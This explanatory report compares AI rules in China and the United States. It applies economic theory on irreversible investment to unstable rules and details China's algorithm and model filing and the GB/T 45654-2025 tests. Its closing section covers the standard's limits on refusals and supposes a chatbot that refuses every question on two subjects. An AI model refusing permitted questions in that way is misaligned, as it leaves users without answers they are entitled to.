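# AI rules in China and the United States: how companies adapt to stable rules and to sudden changes

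## What rules do AI developers face in China and in the United States?

People who compare artificial intelligence (AI) rules in China and the United States often say that China's are strict but companies can plan for them, while US rules are light but change without warning.

Neither country has one general AI law. China has a series of national rules, most aimed at a particular kind of online service, and one internet regulator coordinates them. Companies must give that regulator details of certain algorithms, and since 2023 they have had to pass government testing before offering a chatbot or an image generator to the public. In the United States, the federal government regulates AI mostly through presidential orders and powers that Congress gave agencies for other purposes, while the states pass their own AI laws.

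An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2024) praised Chinese regulators for withdrawing some of their most daunting requirements after feedback from industry, and argued that the lack of US guidelines left business leaders uncertain. The events of June 2026 raised a different concern about the US, that federal demands can appear and disappear within weeks.

### China's main rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the filing systems. Creemers (2018), in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China*, describes it as the primary regulator for online content and dates its rise to a 2013 crackdown on social media. The AI rules reflect that history. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, finds that controlling information is a central goal of the first three AI rules, though they also address issues such as working conditions and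 pricing. Sheehan calls the CAC the clear leader among the agencies involved, but says its position may weaken as regulation moves beyond online content. The CAC seldom acts alone, and it issued the first of these rules with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator.

That first rule, the recommendation-algorithm provisions, took effect on 1 March 2022. Its scope is wider than its name suggests. According to the English text by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, it covers algorithms that personalise a feed, rank items, filter search results, dispatch workers or generate content. Sheehan traces the rule to a Communist Party backlash in 2017 against the news apps of ByteDance, the company that later launched TikTok, because algorithms rather than editors chose what their readers saw.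 Concerns about the treatment of delivery riders and price discrimination, among others, later contributed to the rule. The rule also gave users the right to switch recommendations off.

The provisions also introduced algorithm filing (*suanfa bei'an*), which requires companies to give the CAC details of certain algorithms through an online system. Companies must file within ten working days after launching a service, so filing does not by itself delay a launch. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,400 to 14,000 US dollars), which is trivial for a large platform. In grave cases, the authorities can also order a company to suspend updates, which would hurt it far more.

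The authorities issued the deep synthesis provisions next, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2023) gives 25 November 2022 as the date of issue and 10 January 2023 as the date they took effect. "Deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent helped to popularise, is a politer name for deepfakes. The provisions cover synthetic text, images, audio and video. Providers must check users' real names, label content that might mislead the public, and use the filing system that the 2022 rule set up. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) points out that companies supplying the underlying technology must use the filing system too. A firm that only sells a model to an app maker therefore has its own filing duty.

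ChatGPT's success prompted a third rule within months. The CAC published a draft in April 2023, and the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures) took effect on 15 August 2023. The draft would have required training data and model output to be "true and accurate", a standard that Sheehan thought chatbots might never meet. The final text, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces in English, instead calls for "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable. Providers must still use lawfully sourced data, stop and report illegal output, explain their training data to inspectors on request, and uphold the "Core Socialist Values". Services that can sway public opinion need both a security assessment and an algorithm filing. These requirements developed into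 the model filing, a heavier procedure in which authorities test a service before its public launch.

Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling measures have required a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for the general duties in the Interim Measures. According to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed types of risk. A company may not collect training data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information.

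The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. It carries more weight than that label suggests, because its stated purpose is to support filing, testing and registration (*dengji*), a lighter local procedure for applications that call a model already filed. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard and are among the companies tested against it. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the more stringent parts in an industry that is so competitive and replaces its models so quickly.

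An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added a clause on AI. The national legislature passed this law, so it ranks above all the rules described so far. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no numerical test for developers.

China has kept adding rules. On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published draft measures on services that imitate human personality and form emotional ties with users, and took comments until 25 January. The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) describes a third version of China's AI safety governance framework, published that September, which covers AI agents and the loss of human control over advanced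 systems. The framework is more guidance than binding rule. In October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance on technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, according to China Money Network's *Divergent Paths* (2026).

### Which services China's rules cover

A company must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The definition comes from 2018 rules, translated by Creemers, that covered online platforms, not AI. It includes specific types of service, including forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and mini-apps, as well as any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or that could incite the public "to engage in specific activities".

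The second part has no clear limit. Even a recipe chatbot, which seems an unlikely tool for mass mobilisation, answers strangers in free text, so a cautious lawyer would hesitate to call it exempt. In practice the test covers most services open to the public. The 2018 rules also let local cyberspace offices and the police tell a company in writing that it needs a security assessment, so the company's own reading of the phrase is not final.

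Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The April 2023 draft had no such limit. A bank can therefore give its staff a model for summarising contracts without coming under the Interim Measures, but they apply once it puts the model into its customer app. A laboratory that trains a very capable model and uses it only internally does not have to file it with the CAC, though other laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

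The Interim Measures count a company as a provider even when it offers its model only through a programming interface, which lets other firms' software use the model. But they do not make clear whether an interface sold only to business customers is a service to "the public". Under a separate article, if a foreign service reaches users in China and breaks the rules, the CAC can have other authorities block it by technical means.

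### Where US rules come from

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compared eight jurisdictions as of mid-August 2026 in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They write that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Much of the federal approach relies on executive policy and agencies' existing powers, and many of the binding rules for specific uses come from state law. A US developer therefore has to monitor executive policy, federal agencies and state law.

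Executive orders are the most visible US rules for AI developers. An order instructs federal agencies, which apply it to companies using their existing powers. President Biden's order of October 2023 required major developers to share safety assessments with the federal government, though Fortune (2025) calls it largely voluntary. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and ordered a new plan to remove barriers to AI development. The radio station KEDM (2026) reported that by July 2026 his administration, which had promised to be hands-off, had begun to vet cutting-edge models for cybersecurity risks. Neither change required an act of Congress.

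Export controls are older and have more force. They let the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and in AI the department had mainly used them on advanced chips. In the June 2026 directive, the department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the US developer Anthropic. It later lifted them. The National Committee on US-China Relations, NCUSCR (2026), describes this as the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself as a controlled item. The directive applied to the models themselves, whereas China's filing rules apply to a Chinese developer when it offers a service to the public.

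When the government buys AI systems, it can write conditions into the procurement contract. These conditions bind only the companies that want to sell to it.

Agencies also test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The main partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists security, energy, Treasury and White House offices that also do some of this work, and concludes that no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. A June 2026 executive order began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities. Asia Society calls the process voluntary, contested and incomplete. No single office can give a developer a binding answer before a launch on whether the US government will object,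 whereas a developer in China knows which office to ask.

State statutes look the most like ordinary regulation. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to mitigate risks, and University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* discusses it alongside Californian laws on digital replicas of people and discrimination in hiring. It is unclear whether such laws will survive, because the Trump administration favours a "minimally burdensome" national approach and has sought to limit more demanding state laws. The strongest tool for limiting them is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but an executive order alone cannot achieve it.

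### Stringency, stability and predictability

The popular comparison of the two countries' rules conflates several properties, which three terms help to separate. *Stringency* is how much a rule demands of a company. *Stability* is how rarely the rule changes and how much notice companies get when it does. *Predictability* is how well a company can tell in advance what a regulator will require or decide.

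Everyday rules show that strictness, stability and clarity can vary independently. A ban on drivers having any alcohol is strict, but it can stay in place for decades, and every driver can apply it before leaving the house. Free parking on a city street requires nothing of drivers, but they cannot rely on it if the council may put up a no-parking sign overnight. A restaurant that has asked for "smart dress" since 1970 has a stable rule, but a guest in clean trainers still does not know whether he will be let in.

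Saying that companies can "plan for" China's rules implies that the rules are both stable and predictable, but evidence for one may not support the other. The 90 percent threshold in GB/T 45654-2025 gives engineers a specific target. The deep synthesis provisions are less predictable because they require content to "adhere to the correct political direction", and wording like that can stay the same for years while its meaning changes. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) argues that some Chinese requirements are so vague that they in effect shift power from technology companies to regulators, who can then force whatever changes they want.

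O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan warned in 2023 that the next administration can undo US rules that rest on a federal department's own rulemaking or interpretation. They gave the example of requirements to explain algorithmic credit decisions, which changed between the Trump and Biden presidencies. A state statute with a published text and a starting date is more stable, at least until Congress or a court removes it.

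Not everyone who shapes Chinese policy treats stability as the aim. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, told the podcast host Kuo in *Agile Governance* that a thorough rulemaking process takes so long that the technology has changed by the time it ends. Xue thinks AI regulators must give up on being comprehensive and "have to move fast".

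## Why would the stability of a rule matter, apart from its strictness?

A company can choose how to obey a rule. It can pay people to check each product by hand, or build software that does most of the checking. Software usually costs less over several years, but the company cannot recover the money if the government drops the rule. Its choice depends on how long it expects the rule to last as well as on how strict the rule is. Economists worked out the logic of such choices between about 1980 and 1994, mostly with factories and machines in mind.

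### The value of waiting

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that the rule taught to business students, to invest in a project when its expected income exceeds its cost, is wrong when a firm cannot undo the investment but could make it later. His example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today yields an average profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the average profit is $386 in today's money. The firm loses a year of sales by waiting, but it avoids building the factory if the price falls.

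Pindyck compares the chance to invest with a call option, which is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost of investing. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the analogy into a general account of how firms invest and what this means for government policy.

A decade earlier, the economist who later chaired the US Federal Reserve had reduced the decision to a comparison of two numbers. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that he published as a journal article in 1983, a firm should invest now only if

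cost of delay > chance of regretting the investment × size of the regret.

Good news does not appear in this formula because a firm that would invest anyway gains nothing by waiting to hear that the investment is even better than it thought. Only the possibility of bad news makes waiting worthwhile. The firm also has no reason to delay if it expects to learn nothing new by next year.

Bernanke gives the example of an energy-importing country whose foreign suppliers have formed a cartel. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it. While nobody knows whether the cartel will survive, they may buy neither, even though both kinds would earn money. Once they know, they invest heavily. Stokey, an economist at the University of Chicago, finds the same pause and rush in a model of a one-time tax change that the government is likely to settle soon.

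### A worked example

Suppose an automated compliance system costs 10 and saves 3 a year for five years, compared with doing the work by hand. The company must obey the rule from the first day, but it can delay automating the work.

If the rule is sure to last, building now costs the company 10 and saves it 15, a gain of 5. Waiting a year would leave four years of savings and a gain of 2, so the company builds now.

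Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the government scraps the rule after the first year.

| | Rule survives (60%) | Government scraps the rule (40%) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 15 − 10 = 5 | 3 − 10 = −7 | 0.2 |
| Wait a year, then build if the rule survives | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The company waits. Building now would still pay on average, but waiting pays more.

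The example assumes that money next year is worth as much as money today, and that the system is worthless once the rule ends. It also assumes that the company learns for certain at the end of the first year whether the rule will stay, and that it cares only about the average outcome.

Bernanke's formula gives the same answer. Delay costs the company 3, the saving it misses in the first year. The expected regret is 4, which is the 0.4 chance of repeal times the 10 the company would have spent on a system it no longer needs. The two amounts are equal when the chance of repeal is 30 percent, so the company builds at once if the chance is lower and waits if it is higher.

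Making the rule twice as strict does not necessarily change this. If the system costs 20 and saves 6 a year, every gain and loss in the table doubles, and the company still waits whenever the chance of repeal is above 30 percent. More money is at stake, but whether the company commits it now still depends on how stable the rule is. In practice, a stricter rule may raise the cost of manual checking faster than the cost of software, which would favour building.

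Reusable parts make a larger difference. If the company could salvage 4 from the system after a repeal, perhaps by reusing the logging software for another rule, its regret would fall to 6. The expected regret would then be 2.4, less than 3, so the company would build despite the uncertainty.

A company can put less money into compliance under an unstable rule and still be better off. Suppose that manual compliance costs 4 a year and automated compliance costs 1. Under the lasting rule, the company's cheapest plan costs 15 over five years. Under the rule that may disappear, its cheapest plan costs 12.4 on average, because it may soon have nothing to comply with.

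Instability is more obviously harmful when a new rule may be imposed. A developer that has just trained a model, or a customer that has built a product around it, has to worry that a sudden restriction, such as the June 2026 directive, could make it regret investing in the product itself.

### When investors doubt that a policy will last

Rules can also change because a government reverses its own reforms. After the debt crises of the 1980s, many indebted countries reformed their economies, but private investment barely responded. In *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, Rodrik (1989) argued that this was because investors doubted the reforms would last.

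In his model, an investor pays an entry cost to move capital into the activity that a reform favours. If the government reverses the reform, the investor pays an exit cost to leave. For a large reversal, the extra yearly return that the investor needs to cover this risk is

π × (ε + θ),

where π is the yearly chance of reversal, ε is the entry cost and θ is the exit cost, both as shares of the capital. If the two costs add up to three quarters of the capital, a 10 percent chance of reversal has the same effect as a tax of 7.5 percentage points a year on the return. At 20 percent the figure is 15 points. These are large amounts. Rodrik puts 7.5 points at two to three times a reasonable interest rate after inflation.

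A good reform can therefore reduce investment if investors doubt that it will last. Suppose a reform raises returns by 10 percentage points but replaces a worse policy that everyone expected to last. With the same entry and exit costs, the reform encourages investment only if investors put the yearly chance of its collapse below 13.3 percent. Above that, the old policy was better for investment, even though it caused more distortion.

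This is about the best theoretical support available for the claim that strict Chinese rules might suit companies better than light US ones. But under the same formula, a light regime is still better if it leaves companies with enough extra profit to cover the risk of a reversal. Which regime is better for investment depends on the size of the burden, the chance of change and the cost of getting out, and nobody can determine these from the text of the rules.

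Rodrik adds that doubt can be self-fulfilling. If investors stay away because they expect a reform to fail, the government has less reason to keep it. But investment that does come can outlast the policy, because after a small reversal, leaving may cost more than staying.

The theory gives clearer predictions about when firms invest than about how much capital they end up with. *Investment under Uncertainty* and its successors treat the right to wait as valuable, but a firm that cannot sell its equipment also keeps more of it in bad times than it would like. For this reason, *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (1999) concludes that more uncertainty can raise or lower a firm's capital in the long run.

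### What the investment data show

To test these ideas, economists need to measure uncertainty about policy. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) counted articles in ten US newspapers that mentioned all three of the economy, policy and uncertainty. Human readers also checked a sample of the articles. Of those that did concern policy uncertainty, 68 percent discussed which policies the government would adopt or when, 47 percent discussed the effects of policies, and only 10 percent discussed who would make the decisions.

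Baker and colleagues compared firms within the same period. Comparing good years with bad ones would have proved little, because recessions bring both uncertainty and low investment. A missile maker earns much of its revenue from the federal government and a clothing shop earns almost none, so uncertainty about federal spending should affect the missile maker more. Their data covered 21,636 listed US firms from 1985 to 2012.

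The exposed firms did cut back more. Between 2006 and 2012 the uncertainty index rose by 135 percent. For a firm that sold a quarter of its output to the government, the estimates imply a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the typical rate of 4.2 percent. Employment growth fell by 4.6 percentage points, more than the average yearly growth of 3.4 percent. The effect on sales was too small to distinguish from chance. That fits the theory, because a firm can postpone hiring and building while still selling what it already makes.

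Most of this concerns government spending. For regulation, the study's best evidence comes from health care and finance, where the researchers built an uncertainty index for each sector from articles about its policies. When uncertainty about health policy or financial regulation rose, firms in that sector invested less, though the effect in finance was small. The study found no clear effect on employment.

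Baker and colleagues also looked at whole economies and found that in the United States, a rise in the index like the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 came before a fall of about 1.1 percent in industrial production and 0.35 percent in employment. A version that pooled twelve countries, including China, gave similar results but no separate estimate for China. The researchers caution that uncertainty may cause a downturn, or bad economic news may cause both the uncertainty and the downturn. When they took account of consumer confidence, the effect on US production shrank by a third to a half.

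*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) used the same index, so its results are not fully independent. A digest of the study, *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)* (Szudejko, 2016), reports that a doubling of policy uncertainty went with a fall of about 8.7 percent in investment rates across 10,278 US firms between 1987 and 2013. Uncertainty may account for roughly a third of the 32 percent fall in investment between 2007 and 2009.

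Gulen and Ion also found a stronger effect in firms whose investments were harder to reverse. This is the study's most useful test of the theory, because general pessimism about the economy would not obviously affect those firms most. The timing also fits the theory. According to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), the effect grew over the first four to five quarters and lasted up to eight, and firms then made up for some of the investment they had postponed. Karolyi notes in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty* that the link does not simply follow the election calendar, since disputes over the debt ceiling and the budget also move the index.

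### Published guidance and medical devices

ITIF's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* (2011), a review by a US technology think tank, separates two kinds of uncertainty about rules. A firm faces policy uncertainty when it expects that a new rule may come, and compliance uncertainty when it does not know whether its product satisfies an existing rule or how long it will take to find out. This distinction roughly matches the one between stability and predictability.

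Medical devices offer a good test of predictability, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk devices before companies can sell them. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first companies to enter new device categories spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than the companies that followed. By Stern's rough estimate, a delay of this length costs a company more than 7 percent of what it spends in all to get a new high-risk device onto the market.

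Stern found that approval times for medical devices had little to do with how novel a device was, but fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports an estimate from a talk by Stern that, after the FDA issued guidance on nine devices, approvals for later entrants took about 40 percent (6.1 months) less time. The guidance told companies what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate it.

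Nine devices is a small number, and the FDA did not choose them at random. An agency may publish a guideline once its reviewers have learned enough to write one, so some of the later speed may come from their experience rather than from the guideline. Even so, the result suggests that new technology is not the only reason regulators are slow. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they have more trouble paying for a long wait.

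Guidance can also make a rule stricter in practice. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, recommends that guidance serve as a "genuine safe harbour" and not become mandatory. Under a safe harbour, a company that follows the guidance can be sure it complies with the rule, but it may choose another method. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 is less clearly optional, because it is officially only recommended but is used in filing tests.

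Strictness still matters when rules are clear. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied four decades of changes to US device rules and found that looser requirements increased innovation and brought in more companies. The looser requirements also exposed companies to more lawsuits, because official clearance had given them some legal protection.

### From factories and devices to AI

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, apply this literature to US disputes over AI laws. They argue that uncertainty disrupts innovation far more than regulation itself does. Their evidence that uncertainty delays investment is good, but their evidence for the comparison with regulation is weaker. Research they cite on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, covered 61 countries and found that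 firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost 8 percent of their profits on average after the law took effect, with larger losses among small technology firms. Companies had two years' notice of the GDPR, so sudden change can hardly explain the loss, though confusion about how to comply may explain part of it.

None of the investment or device studies described here measured how AI companies respond to AI rules. Both investment studies end by 2013 and cover listed US firms, whereas many AI developers are private or Chinese. They count spending on buildings and equipment, which would include a data centre but miss most of the work of testing a model or filtering its training data. The newspaper index measures worry about policy in general, so it would hardly move if a company faced one very uncertain rule in an otherwise calm year.

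The approval process for Stern's devices is closer to China's model filing, in which a company also needs approval before launch. But a device may stay on the market for many years, while a developer may replace an AI model within months, so a delay of 7.2 months could use up most of the model's commercial life. Waiting therefore does much more harm to a company in AI than in most of the industries these economists had in mind. Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest quickly to get ahead of a competitor, and that the less time it has to delay, the less the value of waiting affects its decision.

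With that caveat, the theory and the evidence on guidance lead to several predictions:

- Companies that expect a rule to last will build systems designed for it. Companies that doubt it will comply by hand, or pay extra for tools that they can reuse elsewhere. If China's rules really are more stable, Chinese developers should have more specialised compliance engineering than US developers.
- A known decision date will produce a pause and then a rush. A developer may postpone spending on a state AI law while a court decides whether the law stands. Wording that stays vague for years gives it no such reason to wait, because next year will be no clearer.
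- Instability will matter most for commitments that are hard to undo, such as a data centre or a customer's product that works with only one model. It will also weigh more on companies that depend on government contracts. It will matter little for a content filter that an engineer can rewrite in an afternoon.
- Fierce competition will weaken the urge to wait. Leading developers may launch on time under uncertain rules and protect themselves in other ways, for example with backup plans, while their customers line up a second supplier. This makes the theory harder to test, since a punctual launch does not show that the uncertainty was harmless.
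- Published tests and application requirements will shorten approval for companies that arrive later, and small companies will benefit most. The first company with a new kind of service will wait longest.
- Some compliance systems will outlive the rules that prompted them. Once a company has paid for a monitoring system, it may keep the system after a repeal if running it costs little and it still catches faults.

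## How does an AI service get through China's filing and testing?

A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the public in China usually has to complete an algorithm filing, which is mostly paperwork, and a model filing, which includes government tests. If its app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company registers instead of completing the model filing.

Accounts differ on which products need both filings. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, gives the example of a product that combines a generative model, which needs a model filing, with search and ranking algorithms, which need an algorithm filing. But most generative services seem to go through algorithm filing too. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, analysed the public list of algorithm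 filings as of November 2025 and found that 67 percent were generative AI services for end users. Another 20 percent were generative technology that one company supplies to others.

### Algorithm filing

The company files through a CAC website. It can enter details of its algorithm only after the CAC has checked the company's identity. A guide from the Guangzhou city government lists four main documents: a letter of commitment, a description of how the company assigns responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text the company proposes to publish. The company must also name a person responsible for the algorithm and upload that person's identity document and proof of employment.

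The CAC provides seven templates for the self-assessment, one for each type of algorithm. According to Pi and colleagues, every template requires the company to explain how it reduces risks and protects users' rights. The other requirements differ by type. A news app must describe how its recommendations keep content diverse, a delivery platform must evaluate its dispatch algorithm's decisions, and a chatbot provider must cover the security of its model and data.

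Two of the templates are for generative AI, one for companies that serve end users and one for companies that supply the technology to other businesses. The same model may need both. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, notes that Baidu filed its Ernie model once for its consumer app and website and again for its products for business customers.

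The authorities learn more from a filing than the public does. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, studied the registry website's user manual and found that a company must name every dataset on which it trained the algorithm, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They found no sign that officials receive the code. The public entries are much less detailed. The social media platform Weibo, for example, said that its "hot search" list adds up three measures of popularity and multiplies the total by an interaction rate, a method an outsider could have roughly guessed.

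It is also unclear how much officials can do with the unpublished part. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms at a meeting with the CAC.

Once the documents are complete, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to grant the filing and issue a number, which the company must display in its app or on its website. If something is missing, officials must refuse within the same period and explain why. In the text that Toner and colleagues translated, incomplete material is the only ground for refusing a filing, so a company can predict the outcome fairly well. But the authorities can still carry out their own security assessment and set a deadline for fixing problems, and they can cancel a filing that a company obtained with false information.

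A company has ten working days after launch to file, but this may not help if it needs an app store. Pi and colleagues report that some stores now ask for a filing number before they list a new app.

### Model filing

The Interim Measures do not mention test accounts or rounds of retesting, which officials developed in practice. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had helped companies through the process. One said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

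Guangzhou's guide sets out the steps for companies in Guangdong province:

1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents, tests the model itself and sets up test accounts for officials.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, it gives the company feedback, and the company changes the documents or the model and submits them again.
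4. When the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical evaluation.
5. The national CAC issues a filing number. If the model does not pass at this stage, the company has to file again.

The most important document is the company's safety self-assessment. The company also files its user service agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords, and the questions it used to test the model. The guide also lists a privacy policy and information about the training data, the content review system and the programming interface.

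The company has to supply two kinds of test account, one with its content filters on and one with them off. Officials can use the first to see what the public would see and the second to check how the model behaves without filters, so the company cannot rely on a good filter to hide problems in the model itself.

Officials may also compare the working product with the paperwork. According to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a consultancy that sells help with these filings, a mismatch between the two is a common cause of delay. If the self-assessment describes a safeguard that does not work in the test account, the company may have to fix a lot before it can continue.

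Some of the lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said that these offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. Some believed that the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing. No official account described what the testers asked, though everyone expected politically and socially sensitive content to come first. Companies might have to retrain a model several times before the CAC was satisfied.

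One lawyer said that a company cannreally fail, because it can adjust the model and try again, though some companies may repeat this for a long time. The 2022 provisions give officials 30 working days to process an algorithm filing, but Sabio knows of no guaranteed national processing time for a model filing. Even a company that has read the rules closely may therefore not know which month it can launch.

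Once a service is approved, the CAC adds it to a public list that it updates periodically. The latest update, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026), lists services that completed filing or registration in September and October. In it, the CAC reminds companies to show users the model's name and number, either prominently or on the product's details page.

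### The lighter route and later changes

The local office handles registration, and the company does not need to submit a safety assessment report. It receives a "launch number" instead of a filing number.

Pi and colleagues describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without prior approval of substance. Guangdong's procedure seems to involve a little more, because the Guangzhou guide calls for test accounts and test questions for registration too, and officials issue the launch number only after a review.

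Suppose a small company wants to launch a recipe chatbot. If it sends its users' questions to Alibaba's filed Qwen model and adds only instructions about cooking, registration should be enough. Sabio thinks registration will often be enough even if the chatbot looks up recipes in a database before the model answers. But if the company retrains the model on cookbooks, which changes the model's weights, it probably needs a full model filing. It also needs one if it runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers, even if it doesn't change the weights. If the chatbot calls a foreign model that nobody has filed in China, registration will not normally be available.

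Yin and colleagues add that the CAC is more cautious about products that depend on foreign software services or infrastructure, which lie outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the content controls China requires. The easiest way to launch in China is therefore to build on a Chinese model and change it as little as possible.

Companies must report changes to their filed information within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing a service. Extending a service to a new kind of device can alone require a further filing. The business news outlet Yicai reported on 9 November 2026 that Apple had completed such a filing to add tablets and laptops to Apple Intelligence, the AI features built into its products.

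It is less clear when a new version of a model counts as a change. The national standard calls for companies to reassess a model after an important update, but they do this in-house. For September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China listed 133 newly filed services and only one change to an existing filing. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that, so either most updates do not alter the filed information or many companies do not report them.

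### What the national standard tests

A company can test its own model against GB/T 45654-2025 before applying, and officials and outside testers can also use the standard as a reference.

The 31 risks that the standard lists fall into five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values". They range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting violence or pornography and spreading harmful falsehoods.
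- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of other people, including their privacy, reputation and physical or mental health.
- Two apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical or financial information. They are content that is grossly inaccurate and content that is not wrong but is no help to the user.

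The company starts checking training data before it collects any. It samples each source, such as a website or an open dataset, to apply the 5 percent limit on illegal or "unhealthy" content, and repeats the check on what it has collected. It then filters all the data, and a tester checks the result. At least 96 percent of a sample of 4,000 items must pass human review, and at least 98 percent of a larger sample must pass a software check.

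A source that only just meets the 5 percent limit therefore still needs filtering. If the software recognises all the bad items, the company's filter has to remove about three fifths of them to bring their share down to 2 percent.

The check for personal information allows no violations. A tester draws at least 4,000 items from the full training data, and every item that contains personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If one item in a thousand breaks this rule, the chance of drawing 4,000 items without a violation is about 2 percent. Few companies that train on large numbers of web pages could pass this check if a tester applied it strictly, which somewhat supports CSET's doubts about enforcement.

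The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it at least once a week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company has to decide how to distribute the other 7,500 or more.

To test the model's output, the company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The largest has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer.

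| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Generated content, read by people | 1,000 questions from the bank of 2,000 | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Generated content, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the bank of 2,000 | 90% free of the 31 risks |
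| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Press reports have conflated two of these tests. Keegan's *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance* summarises a Wall Street Journal report and mentions the 2,000 questions and a 95 percent refusal rate in one sentence. The 95 percent applies to a separate, smaller bank of questions that the model should refuse, but a reader could easily conclude that a chatbot must refuse 1,900 of the 2,000. The 2,000 questions test whether the model's output is acceptable, and a careful answer can pass just as well as a refusal.

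The third bank limits how often a model can refuse to answer. It must have at least 20 questions on each of its subjects, which include China's political system, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, among others. If the bank had exactly 500 questions, a chatbot that refused everything about two subjects with 20 questions each would refuse 8 percent of the bank and would probably fail. A developer therefore cannot pass simply by blocking every question that mentions Chinese politics or history.

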